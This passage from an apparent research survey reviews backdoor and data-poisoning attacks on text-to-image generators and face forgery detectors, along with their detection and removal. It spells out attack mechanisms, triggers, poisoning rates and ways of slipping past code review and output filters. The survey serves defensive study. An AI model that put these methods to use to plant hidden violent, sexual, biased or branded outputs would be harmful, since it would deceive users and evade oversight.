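The owner would first have difficulty proving that the company had access to the picture. The company never had the whole picture, so the owner would have to explain how the company's model learned to draw it, and the true explanation is that the owner supplied the pieces. If the original was also online, the owner could claim that the company must have collected it, but examining the training data might disprove this.

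An owner who puts pictures at addresses on a known training list wants companies to copy them, so a court could find that the owner consented to the copying or cannot fairly complain about it. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) describes artists who alter their work so that generators fail to learn from it. They are in the opposite position because they are trying to prevent copying.

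The company would also point out that the owner typed the prompt. Stability made a related argument in the Getty case, calling Getty's test prompts "wilful contrivance". Mishcon de Reya reports that the judge found no evidence that real users would enter prompts taken from Getty's own captions, but accepted some simpler ones as realistic. A list of four or five phrases from the attacker's files would probably be no more realistic than the captions. The comparison is limited because the judge was deciding how ordinary consumers would encounter a trade mark, whereas a single unauthorised copy can infringe copyright. Arranging a test is also not improper in itself, since rights holders routinely buy suspected counterfeits to obtain evidence, although they do not put those counterfeits on sale themselves.

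Even a successful claim might be worth little. If nobody but the owner ever generated the picture, the owner has lost no sales, and the company can block the prompt, as Stability did in the Getty case.

Concealing the scheme could have far worse consequences than losing the case. Two American lawyers behind the firm Prenda Law uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites, demanded money from people who downloaded them and hid their own role from the courts. Both pleaded guilty to federal charges, and one received a 14-year prison sentence in 2019. An owner who poisoned a dataset and told a court that the company had simply taken the picture would also risk prosecution.

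The company would need good records to expose such a scheme. If it had kept its training images and their web addresses, it could search for images that contain pieces of the disputed work and find out who controlled the sites. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model on a few thousand downloaded images and then deleted the images would have much less evidence to present in court.

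## Experiments with faces and the likeness of real people

"Identity forgery" can mean three different things:

- **Likeness substitution:** someone asks for a picture of an unnamed person, such as "a chef", and the generator draws a particular real person.
- **Impersonation:** a face-recognition system accepts a generated face as someone else's.
- **Passing as genuine:** a program built to spot fake faces accepts a generated face as a real photograph.

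Experiments with backdoored generators cover only replacing one person's likeness with another's. Researchers have also made fake faces pass as genuine by planting a backdoor in the program that checks the face instead of the generator. No published experiment appears to have tested faces from a backdoored generator on a face-recognition system, so the link between such generators and impersonation is an inference.

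### A politician in an ordinary scene

Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, made Stable Diffusion 2 draw public figures when the prompt mentioned only a job. When the prompt contains the trigger word, for example "chef", the attacker's code replaces that word's embedding with a mixture:

e = α · e_person + β · e_trigger

Here e_person is the embedding of the politician's name and e_trigger is the original embedding of "chef". The team set α to 1.5 and β to 0.3, so the name has five times the weight of "chef". The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the denoising network should generate an image of the politician in a kitchen.

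The team generated 960 images by combining ten jobs with eight public figures. They used LLaVA, a language model that can process images, to answer two yes-or-no questions about each one. LLaVA classified the person as looking like the chosen figure in 53% of the images and like someone with the requested job in 65%.

The attack is meant to produce pictures that show both the job and the target person, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. Its results for each combination of job, person and phrasing imply a success rate of at most about 35%. The two aims conflict. When the trigger was "doctor", every picture showed the intended person, Barack Obama or Narendra Modi, but LLaVA detected a doctor in only two of the twelve Obama pictures and in none of the Modi pictures. When the trigger was "soldier", all the pictures intended to show Modi showed a soldier, but none showed him.

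Success also varied between people, from 88% for Obama to 14% for Kamala Harris and 3% for Shakira. Roh and colleagues suggest that the generator was trained on more pictures of some figures than others, and that jobs associated with men made the images look less like female targets. Errors by LLaVA may partly explain Shakira's low score. When the team also shifted the embedding from "men" towards "women", people consistently recognised her, but LLaVA answered "no" every time. For famous people overall, LLaVA agreed with the majority of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The paper gives no results for the same prompts without the attack, so some of the matches could be chance resemblances.

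FameBias does its mixing in extra code that runs inside or just after the text encoder, whereas the backdoors described earlier are stored in the model's weights. Reading the code would therefore expose the attack, but comparing the weights with the public original would not. Unless the attacker is the provider, they have to get that code into the victim's system through a tampered module or a dishonest employee. Anyone with that much access could also rewrite the prompt from "a chef" to "Donald Trump as a chef", which might well produce better pictures, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

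### A likeness stored in the weights

Other attacks do store a real person's likeness in the model. An early example was the altered text encoder that caused the model to generate images of Rick Astley. An attacker could also use the personalisation methods described earlier with photographs of a politician, whom Huang and colleagues consider a more damaging target than a generic "person".

In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether a backdoor survives concept erasure, which edits a model so that it no longer draws a certain person or thing. They used four methods to link a random string of letters, the trigger, to each of ten celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier that can recognize about 2,300 celebrities then identified the person in each image. The table shows how often it identified the attacker's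 target when the prompt contained the trigger.

| What the attacker changes | Before erasure | After erasure, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with 1% mismatched pairs | 86% | 0–80% |
| Text encoder | 90% | 0–44% |
| Cross-attention layers | 74% | 0–69% |
| All layers of the denoising network | 92% | 19–82% |

A clean model never drew the target in response to the random string. When the prompt gave the celebrity's real name, the classifier recognised the celebrity in 92% of the clean model's images. The best backdoors therefore produced a likeness about as recognisable as one requested by name.

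Only the attacker is likely to type a random string. The team also tried an invented name, "Alex Morgan Reed", as the trigger, and the target appeared in an average of 86% of images across the four methods. This is closer to likeness substitution, since a user who enters an unknown name expects to see a stranger.

A company that erased a politician from a downloaded model could easily misjudge the result. After one erasure method, the model with the deepest backdoor drew the target in 9% of images when the prompt gave the person's name and in 80% when it contained the trigger. In Roh and colleagues' test, however, erasure reduced FameBias's success rate to 0%, but the attacker's code still directed the model to draw the erased person, so most prompts with the trigger word produced meaningless patterns.

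Poisoning the training data lowered the classifier's recognition of other celebrities from 92% to 77%. The attack also requires the victim to train on the mismatched pairs, which made up 1% of the data in a run of 100,000 steps.

### The untested step to face recognition

A face-verification system reduces a new photograph and an enrolled one to lists of features and accepts them as the same person if the lists are similar enough. The celebrity classifier in Braun and colleagues' experiments has an easier task, because it only picks the best match from a fixed set of names. A generated picture could therefore be recognisable as Morgan Freeman and still fail verification.

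People can attack face verification systems without a backdoored generator. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes photographs altered so that a system matches them to someone else, though human viewers still recognize the original person, and "master faces" that each match many people. In *Face Verification Bypass* (2022), Sarda generated faces that looked different from the claimed person but had similar feature vectors, and used them to get past a custom verifier and the photo checks on dating apps.

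The backdoor can also be in the face verifier. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) presents an attack that trains the system to accept one particular person's face as a match for any identity that person claims. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and the system was 94% accurate on ordinary pairs of faces.

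To test whether pictures from triggered prompts can pass face verification as the target, researchers would compare them with enrolled photographs of the target at the verifier's normal threshold. They would also need pictures from a clean generator given the target's name, to see whether the backdoor made any difference. It might make very little, because an attacker who wants to fool a verifier can generate the face with a clean model and has no reason to hide that ability behind a trigger. A backdoor would matter mainly when somebody else makes the picture, for example when a user's generated profile photo unexpectedly matches a stranger.

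### Backdoors in forgery detectors

A forgery detector classifies faces as real or fake. Developers often train it on face datasets that others have assembled, so a dishonest supplier can poison the training data. In the studies below, the backdoor is in the detector rather than the generator.

*Poisoned Forgery Face* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added a faint pattern to real faces in 10% of the training videos and left the labels unchanged. A deepfake detector trained on these videos should then treat the pattern as a sign that a face is real. Some detectors are harder to poison because their training includes fakes made by blending those real faces, so the pattern appears on both real and fake examples. The team got around this with a pattern that changes sharply when blending shifts it by a few pixels.

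The test measured how often a detector rated a fake with the pattern as more real than a fake without it, so 50% means no effect. The rate was 99.7% for a detector trained on ready-made fakes, and 84.5% and 79.8% for two that make their own training fakes by blending images. These are not attack success rates, because a detector can rate a fake as more real and still classify it as fake. In a viewing test, 74 participants saw signs of manipulation in 37% of the images with this pattern and in 50% to 88% of those with older patterns.

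Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, made the pattern depend on a secret passcode, which a data supplier could sell. They poisoned 5% of the training images for each of eight detectors without changing any labels. Between 90% and 98% of fakes with the right pattern then passed as real, while patterns from wrong passcodes worked at most 9% of the time. Heavy blurring almost eliminated the effect. In another experiment, they added the pattern to real faces and labelled them as fake, and the detectors then rejected nearly every real face with the pattern. Someone could use such a backdoor to discredit an authentic photograph.

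The trigger can also be a natural feature of the generated face. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, used StyleGAN to generate faces with unusually broad smiles. They labelled these faces "real" and added them to a forgery detector's training data. They also added faces generated from the same starting numbers but without the exaggerated smile, correctly labelled "fake". With 2.78% of the data poisoned, 97.7% of new fakes with the smile passed as real. The rate rose to 99.3% when the faces also looked unusually young. The detector still caught more than 99% of the attacker's fakes without these features.

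A smile used as a backdoor trigger is harder to remove than a mark added to the image. Rotating the images by ten degrees left the attack's success rate above 98% when the trigger was a smile, but reduced it to 11% when the trigger was a white square in the corner. Twenty-two viewers identified 9% to 14% of the faces with natural triggers, such as a smile, as poisoned, compared with 2% of clean images and 61% of those with the square.

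Han, Yang and colleagues also describe how to make the trigger with Stable Diffusion. They subtract the embedding of "a photo of person" from that of "a photo of person, smile" and add the difference to another prompt's embedding, much as FameBias mixes in a name. A backdoored generator could add such a smile automatically, but the smile would fool only a detector that the attacker had also poisoned.

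### Backdoors that protect people

A backdoor can also stop someone from misusing a person's photographs. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company releasing a generator plant one for people who ask for protection. If a user then tries to teach the generator a protected face with DreamBooth, the generator draws something else, such as Superman, an empty background or a picture with a warning mark.

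The difficulty is that the user's own training could erase the backdoor. The company therefore trains the model on three tasks together:

total loss = backdoor loss + λ₁ · preservation loss + λ₂ · retention loss

The backdoor loss trains the model to draw Superman for "sks person", where "sks" is the invented word that DreamBooth users commonly choose. The preservation loss keeps the model's output for "person" normal. The retention loss trains the model in advance on the protected photographs, using the prompt that the user will probably choose. When the user later trains on the same photographs, the error is already low, so the weights hardly change and the backdoor remains. If the user trains on photographs of an unprotected face instead, the error is high and training overwrites the backdoor.

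PersGuard was tested on five faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The CLIP similarity between the outputs and the protected photographs fell from 0.75–0.91 with a normal model to 0.51–0.55 with PersGuard, while similarity to pictures of Superman rose from 0.59–0.66 to 0.95–0.97. But CLIP compares the general content of images, so a costume alone could account for much of this change. A face-recognition test would have shown more directly whether the person was still identifiable.

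PersGuard is also easy to avoid in its basic form. When users chose a different word and prompt, the outputs were again very similar to the protected images, with a similarity of 0.94. Training the backdoor with varied prompts reduced the similarity to 0.81. The main tests assumed the company had every photograph the user would train on, and the simulated users trained for only 50 steps. A determined user could train longer or start from an older model without the backdoor.

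PersGuard also doesn't address tools that copy a face without retraining the generator. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) proposes a defence against one of these, IP-Adapter, which takes a reference photograph as input. The defence makes small changes to the photograph, so it doesn't need the cooperation of the company that released the generator. However, it can't protect copies that are already online.

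Another protective backdoor restricts what users can do with a face or object that someone has chosen to share. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) proposed this for the dictionary entries that Textual Inversion creates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested such a method in detail in *THEMIS* (2025). The creator of an entry chooses forbidden words, such as "naked" or "on fire", and trains the entry to produce an unrelated picture when a prompt combines it with a forbidden word. A user who downloads an entry for the Eiffel Tower can make paintings of the tower, but a request for the tower on fire returns a red teapot.

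Human inspectors judged that 95% to 100% of the images made with protected entries did not match the forbidden prompts, compared with 2% to 47% for normal entries. The protection also worked for 89% to 95% of images from prompts that misspelled the forbidden words. The protection has limited capacity because each entry contains only about a thousand numbers. When Wu and colleagues censored three groups of words with a different replacement picture for each, the pictures began to merge, producing an alarm clock shaped like a teapot.

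The method assumes that users cannot make their own unprotected entry. This is reasonable for a private person whose photographs only the creator has, but much less so for a celebrity, since the team needed only five pictures to train an entry.

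## Experiments and viewer studies on harmful, biased and promotional images

Some generated images cause harm as soon as someone sees them. Researchers have planted backdoors that make models generate people of one race or sex more often, advertise a brand, or add violence or nudity to an ordinary scene. Biased and promotional images have to pass as normal, so experiments on them need to test what viewers notice. Viewers will easily notice a bloody scene in place of a dog, so for images like that it matters more how often they appear and whether anything stops them before publication.

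### Bias in details the prompt leaves open

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted backdoors that fill in details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the president's hair, clothes or office in "a president writing a letter". The picture therefore still shows everything the user asked for.

The trigger is a pair of ordinary words, a noun with a verb or adjective. For the pair "president" and "writing", the attacker uses GPT-4 to write prompts for a bald president in a red tie who is writing, and Midjourney to generate the images. The attacker then removes any mention of the baldness and the tie from the captions. Each caption still accurately describes its image, so this is clean-label poisoning. The team kept only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3, a filter that developers also use for web data, and about four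 in five passed. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 of these images and 800 normal ones, 400 for each trigger word alone, so that neither word alone would trigger the backdoor.

The biased pictures and their captions cost between $12.80 and $17.80 to produce, which covers about 500 Midjourney generations at two to three cents each and $2.80 for GPT-4. The total excludes the cost of fine-tuning the model or getting the pictures into someone else's training data.

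The table shows how often the bias appeared when the prompt contained both words. Each rate comes from 6,000 images, made from 300 prompts.

| Trigger words | Bias | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
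| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of four to eight times, roughly fits five of the six cases. It does not fit age, because the clean model already drew an old person in 44% of the pictures.

A larger increase doesn't always mean more harm. The clean model drew a woman for only 8.6% of the "cinematic professor" images, so the backdoored model's 68.5% is closer to an even split. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also correct a bias. Unmodified generators also have strong biases. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) gave the generator Kandinsky gender-neutral prompts and had a captioning model describe the images. The captions mentioned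 "man" 2,033 times and "woman" 536 times. A user who notices a bias therefore can't tell from the pictures alone whether an attacker planted it.

Few users would type both trigger words in one prompt. Naseh and colleagues searched large collections of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion users' prompts for test cases, but found too few with both words, so they had GPT-4 write them all. Among LAION-400M's roughly 400 million image captions, "Chinese" and "eating" appear together in 1,873, and "professor" and "cinematic" in seven. If users' prompts resembled those captions, about five in a million would contain "Chinese" and "eating". The bias could affect many more pictures by leaking into prompts with only one trigger word. With "professor" alone, the share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7%, despite the 400 normal examples meant to prevent this.

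The team did not test whether users notice the bias. They assumed that people overlook other details when a picture matches its prompt, and they used CLIP to measure the match. The CLIP scores barely changed, so the pictures still fit the request, but a user could notice that every president is bald.

Human raters checked the automatic judge, LLaVA, on 500 images. For skin colour, LLaVA found the bias in 87.4% of images and the raters in 89.0%, and they agreed on 97.6% of individual images. For the top hat, both found the bias in 73.4% of images but agreed on only 90.4% of individual images, because LLaVA missed the hat about as often as it wrongly detected one. The averages for these two biases are reliable. The paper reports no such check for age, sex or baldness.

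*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related attack that makes scenes gloomier or more cheerful through expressions, posture, style and surroundings. Viewers asked which images were more likely to contain an implanted bias suspected the altered ones 35.8% of the time and normal ones 35.7%, so they evidently could not tell them apart. Someone who generates 50 pictures of students and finds them all sad has much stronger evidence of a bias than someone who sees only one.

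### Logos with and without a trigger word

Vice and colleagues built early examples of promotional backdoors to test their measures of bias. They imagined a marketing agency working with a model provider, and made the words "burger", "coffee" and "drink" in prompts produce images with McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola branding, respectively. They deliberately used automatic captions instead of human raters, so their results don't show how people would respond to the brands.

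Later studies also tie a brand to an everyday word. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) used 125 pictures of Pepsi to make prompts for "cola" produce the Pepsi logo. Clearly recognisable logos appeared in 3.4% of images after four passes through the data and in 54.8% after ten. *Customization under Fire* (2026) describes poisoned adapters that add a brand such as Nike to pictures of sports. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), a generator adds a Nike logo when the prompt says "boy". The logo also lets the attacker recognise and vote for their own model on ranking sites where visitors compare pictures from two unnamed models.

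*Silent Branding Attack* describes an attack that needs no trigger word. It relies on the fact that diffusion models learn to reproduce anything that recurs in their training pictures. After fine-tuning on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it, SDXL also generated the toy in scenes such as a campfire.

To hide a logo in an existing picture, the attacker lets a diffusion model choose the place:

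1. The attacker fine-tunes SDXL on pictures of the logo until it can draw it.
2. The model adds a little noise to the picture and removes it again, guided by a prompt for the logo. After a few rounds, the logo emerges where it looks plausible to the model, for example on a bag or the back of a chair.
3. A detector finds that spot. The attacker goes back to the original picture and repaints only that area, in matching colours and style.
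4. The model enlarges the area and sharpens the logo's details.

The attacker leaves the captions unchanged, then uploads the whole dataset for others to use. The team ran its tests on 3,000 pictures from Midjourney and a set of 78 tarot cards, and counted successes with a logo detector. The figures without a trigger are averages over eight invented logos, with 100 images per test.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney, no trigger | Tarot, no trigger | Midjourney, "4K, high quality" | Midjourney, "backpack" |
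|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, the attacker has to mark a large part of the dataset. Someone who publishes a complete collection could realistically do this, but not someone who slips a few pictures into a web crawl. Tying the logo to a common phrase or object achieves a similar rate with about a twentieth as many marked pictures. The attack also worked on FLUX, with rates of 23.9% for the Midjourney set and 33.9% for tarot cards.

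In one of two tests, human raters acted as people choosing training data and saw 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 originals. They knew that some pictures had been manipulated, and all 25 altered ones contained the same logo, but they rejected few of them. They easily spotted logos that the team had pasted in at random places. GPT-4o, doing the same task, rejected the altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. This is good evidence that a person checking a dataset picture by picture would miss the logo.

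In the other test, raters received a picture of the logo and looked for it in generated images that the detector had counted as successes. They found it in 85% of them. If that rate holds generally, the true success rate is closer to 38% than to the 45% in the table, unless the detector also missed some logos.

Neither test measured whether the logos work as advertising. The paper cites the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer things they have seen before, but the team did not show the generated images to ordinary viewers and ask about the brand. A logo that blends in well enough for a careful inspector to miss it may also do little to increase sales.

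### Passing a logo to the next model

People who like a poisoned generator's pictures may post them online, where others collect them as training data. *Silent Branding Attack* tested whether the logo carries over to a model trained on such pictures. A second model, fine-tuned on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, also drew the logo when prompts didn't mention it.

The more often the logo appeared in the first model's pictures, the more often it appeared in the second's. The team found that a logo in half of the first model's pictures had about the same effect as an attacker marking half of a dataset. Going by the table, the logo would then appear in roughly a quarter of the second model's pictures and a tenth of a third model's. So it can spread without further help from the attacker, but it becomes rarer with each generation. The decline would probably be faster in practice, because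 the second model learned only from the first one's output, while a real dataset would include pictures from many other sources.

None of these experiments trained a classifier on the branded images. The "backpack" version would be the best candidate for such a test, because it puts a recurring mark on a single class of object, as Data-Chain Backdoor does.

### Violent and sexual images

*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor split between two files that hobbyists often download separately, a text encoder and a denoising network. When the prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder replaces the first vector of its output with a fixed, unnatural one. The altered network is trained to generate the attacker's target when it receives that vector.

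Someone who tests the altered network with a normal encoder will see nothing wrong, because the normal encoder never sends the vector. Similarity to a fixed target image was 0.11 in that case, on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with about 0.95 with both parts altered. For an altered encoder with a normal network, the paper shows normal-looking examples but gives no score. However, the attacker needs the victim to choose both files.

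The team tried three targets that could harm or influence viewers. They generated 100 images for each and had GPT-4o judge them:

- "doctor" produced white doctors in 97% of images
- "dog" produced violent or bloody content in 98%
- "electric car" produced a Tesla logo in 94%

The sample is large enough to show that the attack usually works, since 98 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 93% or more. But the paper gives no rates for a clean model. This omission matters a lot for "doctor", because many clean models often draw white doctors anyway, but hardly at all for "dog", because a clean model would very rarely draw a bloody one. The intended target was a white male doctor, but the question to GPT-4o didn't mention sex.

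Users would soon discover the backdoor if its trigger were a word as common as "dog". Jiang and colleagues present long-term concealment as the main advantage of their design, but that concealment would require a much rarer word.

An attacker can also put the trigger in a reference picture. ControlNet is an add-on that makes a generator follow the outlines, depth or pose of a picture the user supplies. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) stamped their company's logo in the bottom right corner of some training photographs, covering a tenth of the area. They extracted the outlines, which still showed the logo, and paired them all with the same sexually explicit image. They used the normal training loss, so an attacker could do this through poisoned data alone, though they expect victims to download an already trained ControlNet.

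Each training set had 1,000 photographs and each test set 100. The table gives the attack success rate for different shares of poisoned data.

| Photographs | Generator | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

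An image counted as a success only if an automatic classifier gave it a probability above 0.7 of being unsafe and CLIP rated it as similar to the target. This is stricter than checking only whether the image is explicit, but no human checked the results. Ten poisoned photographs were often enough for the attack to work. The fall from 98% to 74% in the last row is too large to be due to chance among 100 test images, so results probably vary considerably between training runs. The paper gives only one rate per setting.

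Lapid and Dubin say that pictures made without the trigger are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned ControlNet, but their table of image-quality scores covers only poisoned ControlNets, so it can't support the comparison. They also found that the backdoor hardly worked when they set the ControlNet's influence on the generator below 0.4 of the full setting, so a user who prefers loose guidance might never see it.

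An attacker can more easily get strangers to use a reference picture with a logo in the corner than a prompt containing a Cyrillic letter. For example, the attacker could post free reference pictures with the logo where people expect a watermark. The experiments didn't test this.

### A backdoor in the model's code

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor in the code that defines the text encoder, whereas the other backdoors in this section are in weights or training data. Many published models come with their own code, which users have to allow to run.

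The attacker first collects pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a woman standing" with and without a mention of nudity. The text encoder turns each prompt into numbers, and the difference between the two groups' averages, μ_A − μ_B, points from ordinary scenes towards nude ones. The added code changes the encoder's internal numbers h to

h′ = h + T · λ · (μ_A − μ_B)

where λ sets the strength and T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and practically 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the model therefore behaves as it did before, whereas attacks that retrain the weights always change ordinary pictures a little. Further training doesn't remove the backdoor, because the rule that looks for the trigger has no adjustable weights.

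The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of". The table gives results for 10,481 harmless captions of everyday photographs. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged whether each image contained nudity or violence.

| Generator | Nudity, clean | Nudity, backdoored | Violence, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
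| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

Clean models produced almost no violence. The clean-model figures and the large sample make this the strongest of the three experiments on violent and sexual content, although the paper reports no human check of InstructBLIP's answers. The team also used NudeNet, a nudity detector, as a second automatic measure.

The rates depend heavily on the prompts. With 463 cleaned-up prompts from a collection designed to elicit sexual images, even Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 68.0% for nudity. Briglia and colleagues suggest that newer generators are more susceptible because they add a more expressive text encoder. This is a guess, since the three models differ in many other ways.

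The team also tested whether people would find such code. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students, clean and backdoored versions of two files and 15 minutes to choose which version of each they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version of one file, ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The team then told the participants that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in one of the files.

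The files came from models that read images, not from generators, but the added code was of the same kind. The participants' task was easier than a real user's in one respect, because they already had the right files, but they had very little time. An automatic comparison of a suspect file with a trusted original would list every changed line, and only 1% to 1.5% of each file had changed. That doesn't help when the attacker publishes a new model that has no trusted original.

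An attacker who can run code on the victim's computer could do far more harm than corrupting some images. They might still choose this backdoor because its added lines only do the kind of arithmetic found in any model file, so a scan for dangerous commands would not detect them.

### Output filters and unwitting users

None of the three papers on violent and sexual content reports a success rate for a generator with a safety filter on its output. This is a serious gap because of how success was measured. Lapid and Dubin counted an image as a success only if a classifier flagged it as unsafe, so a service that ran the same classifier with the same threshold on every picture would block all of those images. Briglia and colleagues counted successes with InstructBLIP, which could also be used to filter out those images, though running it would take some computing time.

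Real filters miss much of what they should block. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any backdoor or jailbreak, produced risky images from prompts that asked for them. Each filter below ran on its own.

| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Blood | Average over 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Classifier that reads the prompt | 4% | 20% | 19% |
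| Classifier for unsafe images | 14% | 74% | 67% |
| Q16, another image classifier | 72% | 8% | 47% |

Prompt filters performed best here, but they cannot detect a backdoor that turns "dog" into a violent scene, because the prompt is harmless. Detecting it requires checking the generated image. The two image classifiers miss different content, so a service would need both, or something better, to cover violence as well as sexual content.

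The same figures show that anyone who wants such pictures can get them by prompting an open model, so a backdoor adds little for that person. *Customization under Fire* suggests that an attacker could hide sexual content in an adapter and sell the secret trigger words. Hiding the content might get the file past a hub's moderators, but buyers would pay only for something that ordinary open models don't already offer.

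A backdoor can produce harmful images for users who didn't ask for them. A company might build a colouring-book app on a downloaded generator, test it with a few hundred prompts that don't contain the trigger, and release it. A child who types the trigger would then see the harmful picture before any adult does. An automated system that illustrates articles without an editor could publish it to thousands of readers. A person who checks each picture before posting would delete it and probably stop using the model, but could post pictures of branded backpacks or bald presidents for months without noticing anything wrong.

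## Benchmarks and tests of detection and removal

Someone who downloads a generator can inspect its weights, but a customer of a hosted service sees only the finished images. Researchers have built detectors for both situations. A few check a whole model before anyone uses it. Most check one prompt at a time, so they can reveal a backdoor only when someone enters the trigger. In the results below, the detection rate is the share of backdoored models or triggered prompts that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

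### Triggers in the starting noise

Elijah and TERD defend against backdoors such as BadDiffusion, whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. The defender has the network's weights and tries to reconstruct the pattern from them. BadDiffusion's formula, explained earlier, shows why this is possible. At the noisiest step, a clean network predicts that almost all of its input is noise, so a pattern added to many noise samples appears in its average noise estimate at nearly full strength. A backdoored network has learned to output the noise plus λ_t times the trigger, and λ_t is about 0.5 at that step, so its own trigger appears at about half strength.

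Lin and colleagues, whose BackdoorDM benchmark covers nine attacks and four defences, describe Elijah as a sequence of three steps:

1. Search for a pattern that shifts the network's output as a trigger would, and keeps doing so from step to step.
2. Use the recovered pattern to decide whether the model has a backdoor.
3. If it does, train the model further until the pattern no longer shifts the output, while keeping ordinary images normal.

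TERD roughly estimates the trigger from random noise, then refines the estimate over several sampling steps. It measures how far noise containing the recovered trigger is from ordinary noise, and can use the result to check whether a model is backdoored or whether a single noise input contains the trigger.

In Lin and colleagues' tests on noise inputs, TERD made no errors against BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The triggers, a grey box and a Hello Kitty picture, were easy to see. No test of the noise alone can be this accurate for the faint triggers described earlier. With a trigger of length 1.80, the strength of UIBDiffusion's trigger in an image, catching 95% of triggered noise would mean flagging about 44% of ordinary noise. A defender can avoid this limit by searching the model for the trigger instead, but only if the search recovers it.

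Elijah's results varied much more. The table shows the error between triggered images and the attacker's target, so a successful repair should raise it.

| Attack | Error before Elijah | Error after Elijah | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | +11.65 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | −39.26 |

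BadDiffusion had the same error, 0.36, with a fast sampler that fails to activate its backdoor, so Elijah probably removed that backdoor completely. Elijah barely affected TrojDiff's backdoor and made that model's ordinary images worse. This may be because TrojDiff's network predicts only the noise, while the attacker's sampler corrects for the trigger. On InviBackdoor, whose trigger is optimised to be hard to see, Elijah greatly improved ordinary images but left the backdoor as strong as before, so a defender who checked only image quality would have thought the repair had worked.

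Neither method helps when the trigger is in the prompt, because the starting noise is then perfectly normal.

### Attention maps and neuron activity

A defender with the model's weights can look for triggers in a prompt by examining how the model processes each word. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each region of the image. In an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears and the map for "beach" is strongest elsewhere. A trigger that replaces the whole picture overrides the other words, and all the maps start to look alike.

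T2IShield generates the image, averages each word's map over the 50 denoising steps and calculates

F = average over words of ‖M_i − M̄‖

where M_i is the map for word i and M̄ is the average of all the maps. It flags the prompt if F is below a threshold. A more accurate version also considers how the maps vary together. The team calibrated both versions on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts, so a defender needs examples of the attacks.

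To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield splits the prompt in half and generates a picture from each half. If one picture resembles the full prompt's picture, that half probably contains the trigger, and T2IShield splits it again. A 16-word prompt takes four rounds. If neither picture resembles the full prompt's picture, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 88.9% for T2IShield. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. They tested only *Rickrolling the Artist* and VillanDiffusion, which can both replace an entire picture. EvilEdit changes one object, and when Lin and colleagues plotted its attention maps, the words still had clearly different maps. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, the simple version of T2IShield was right 50% to 53% of the time against EvilEdit, BadT2I and a DreamBooth backdoor, about the same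 as guessing.

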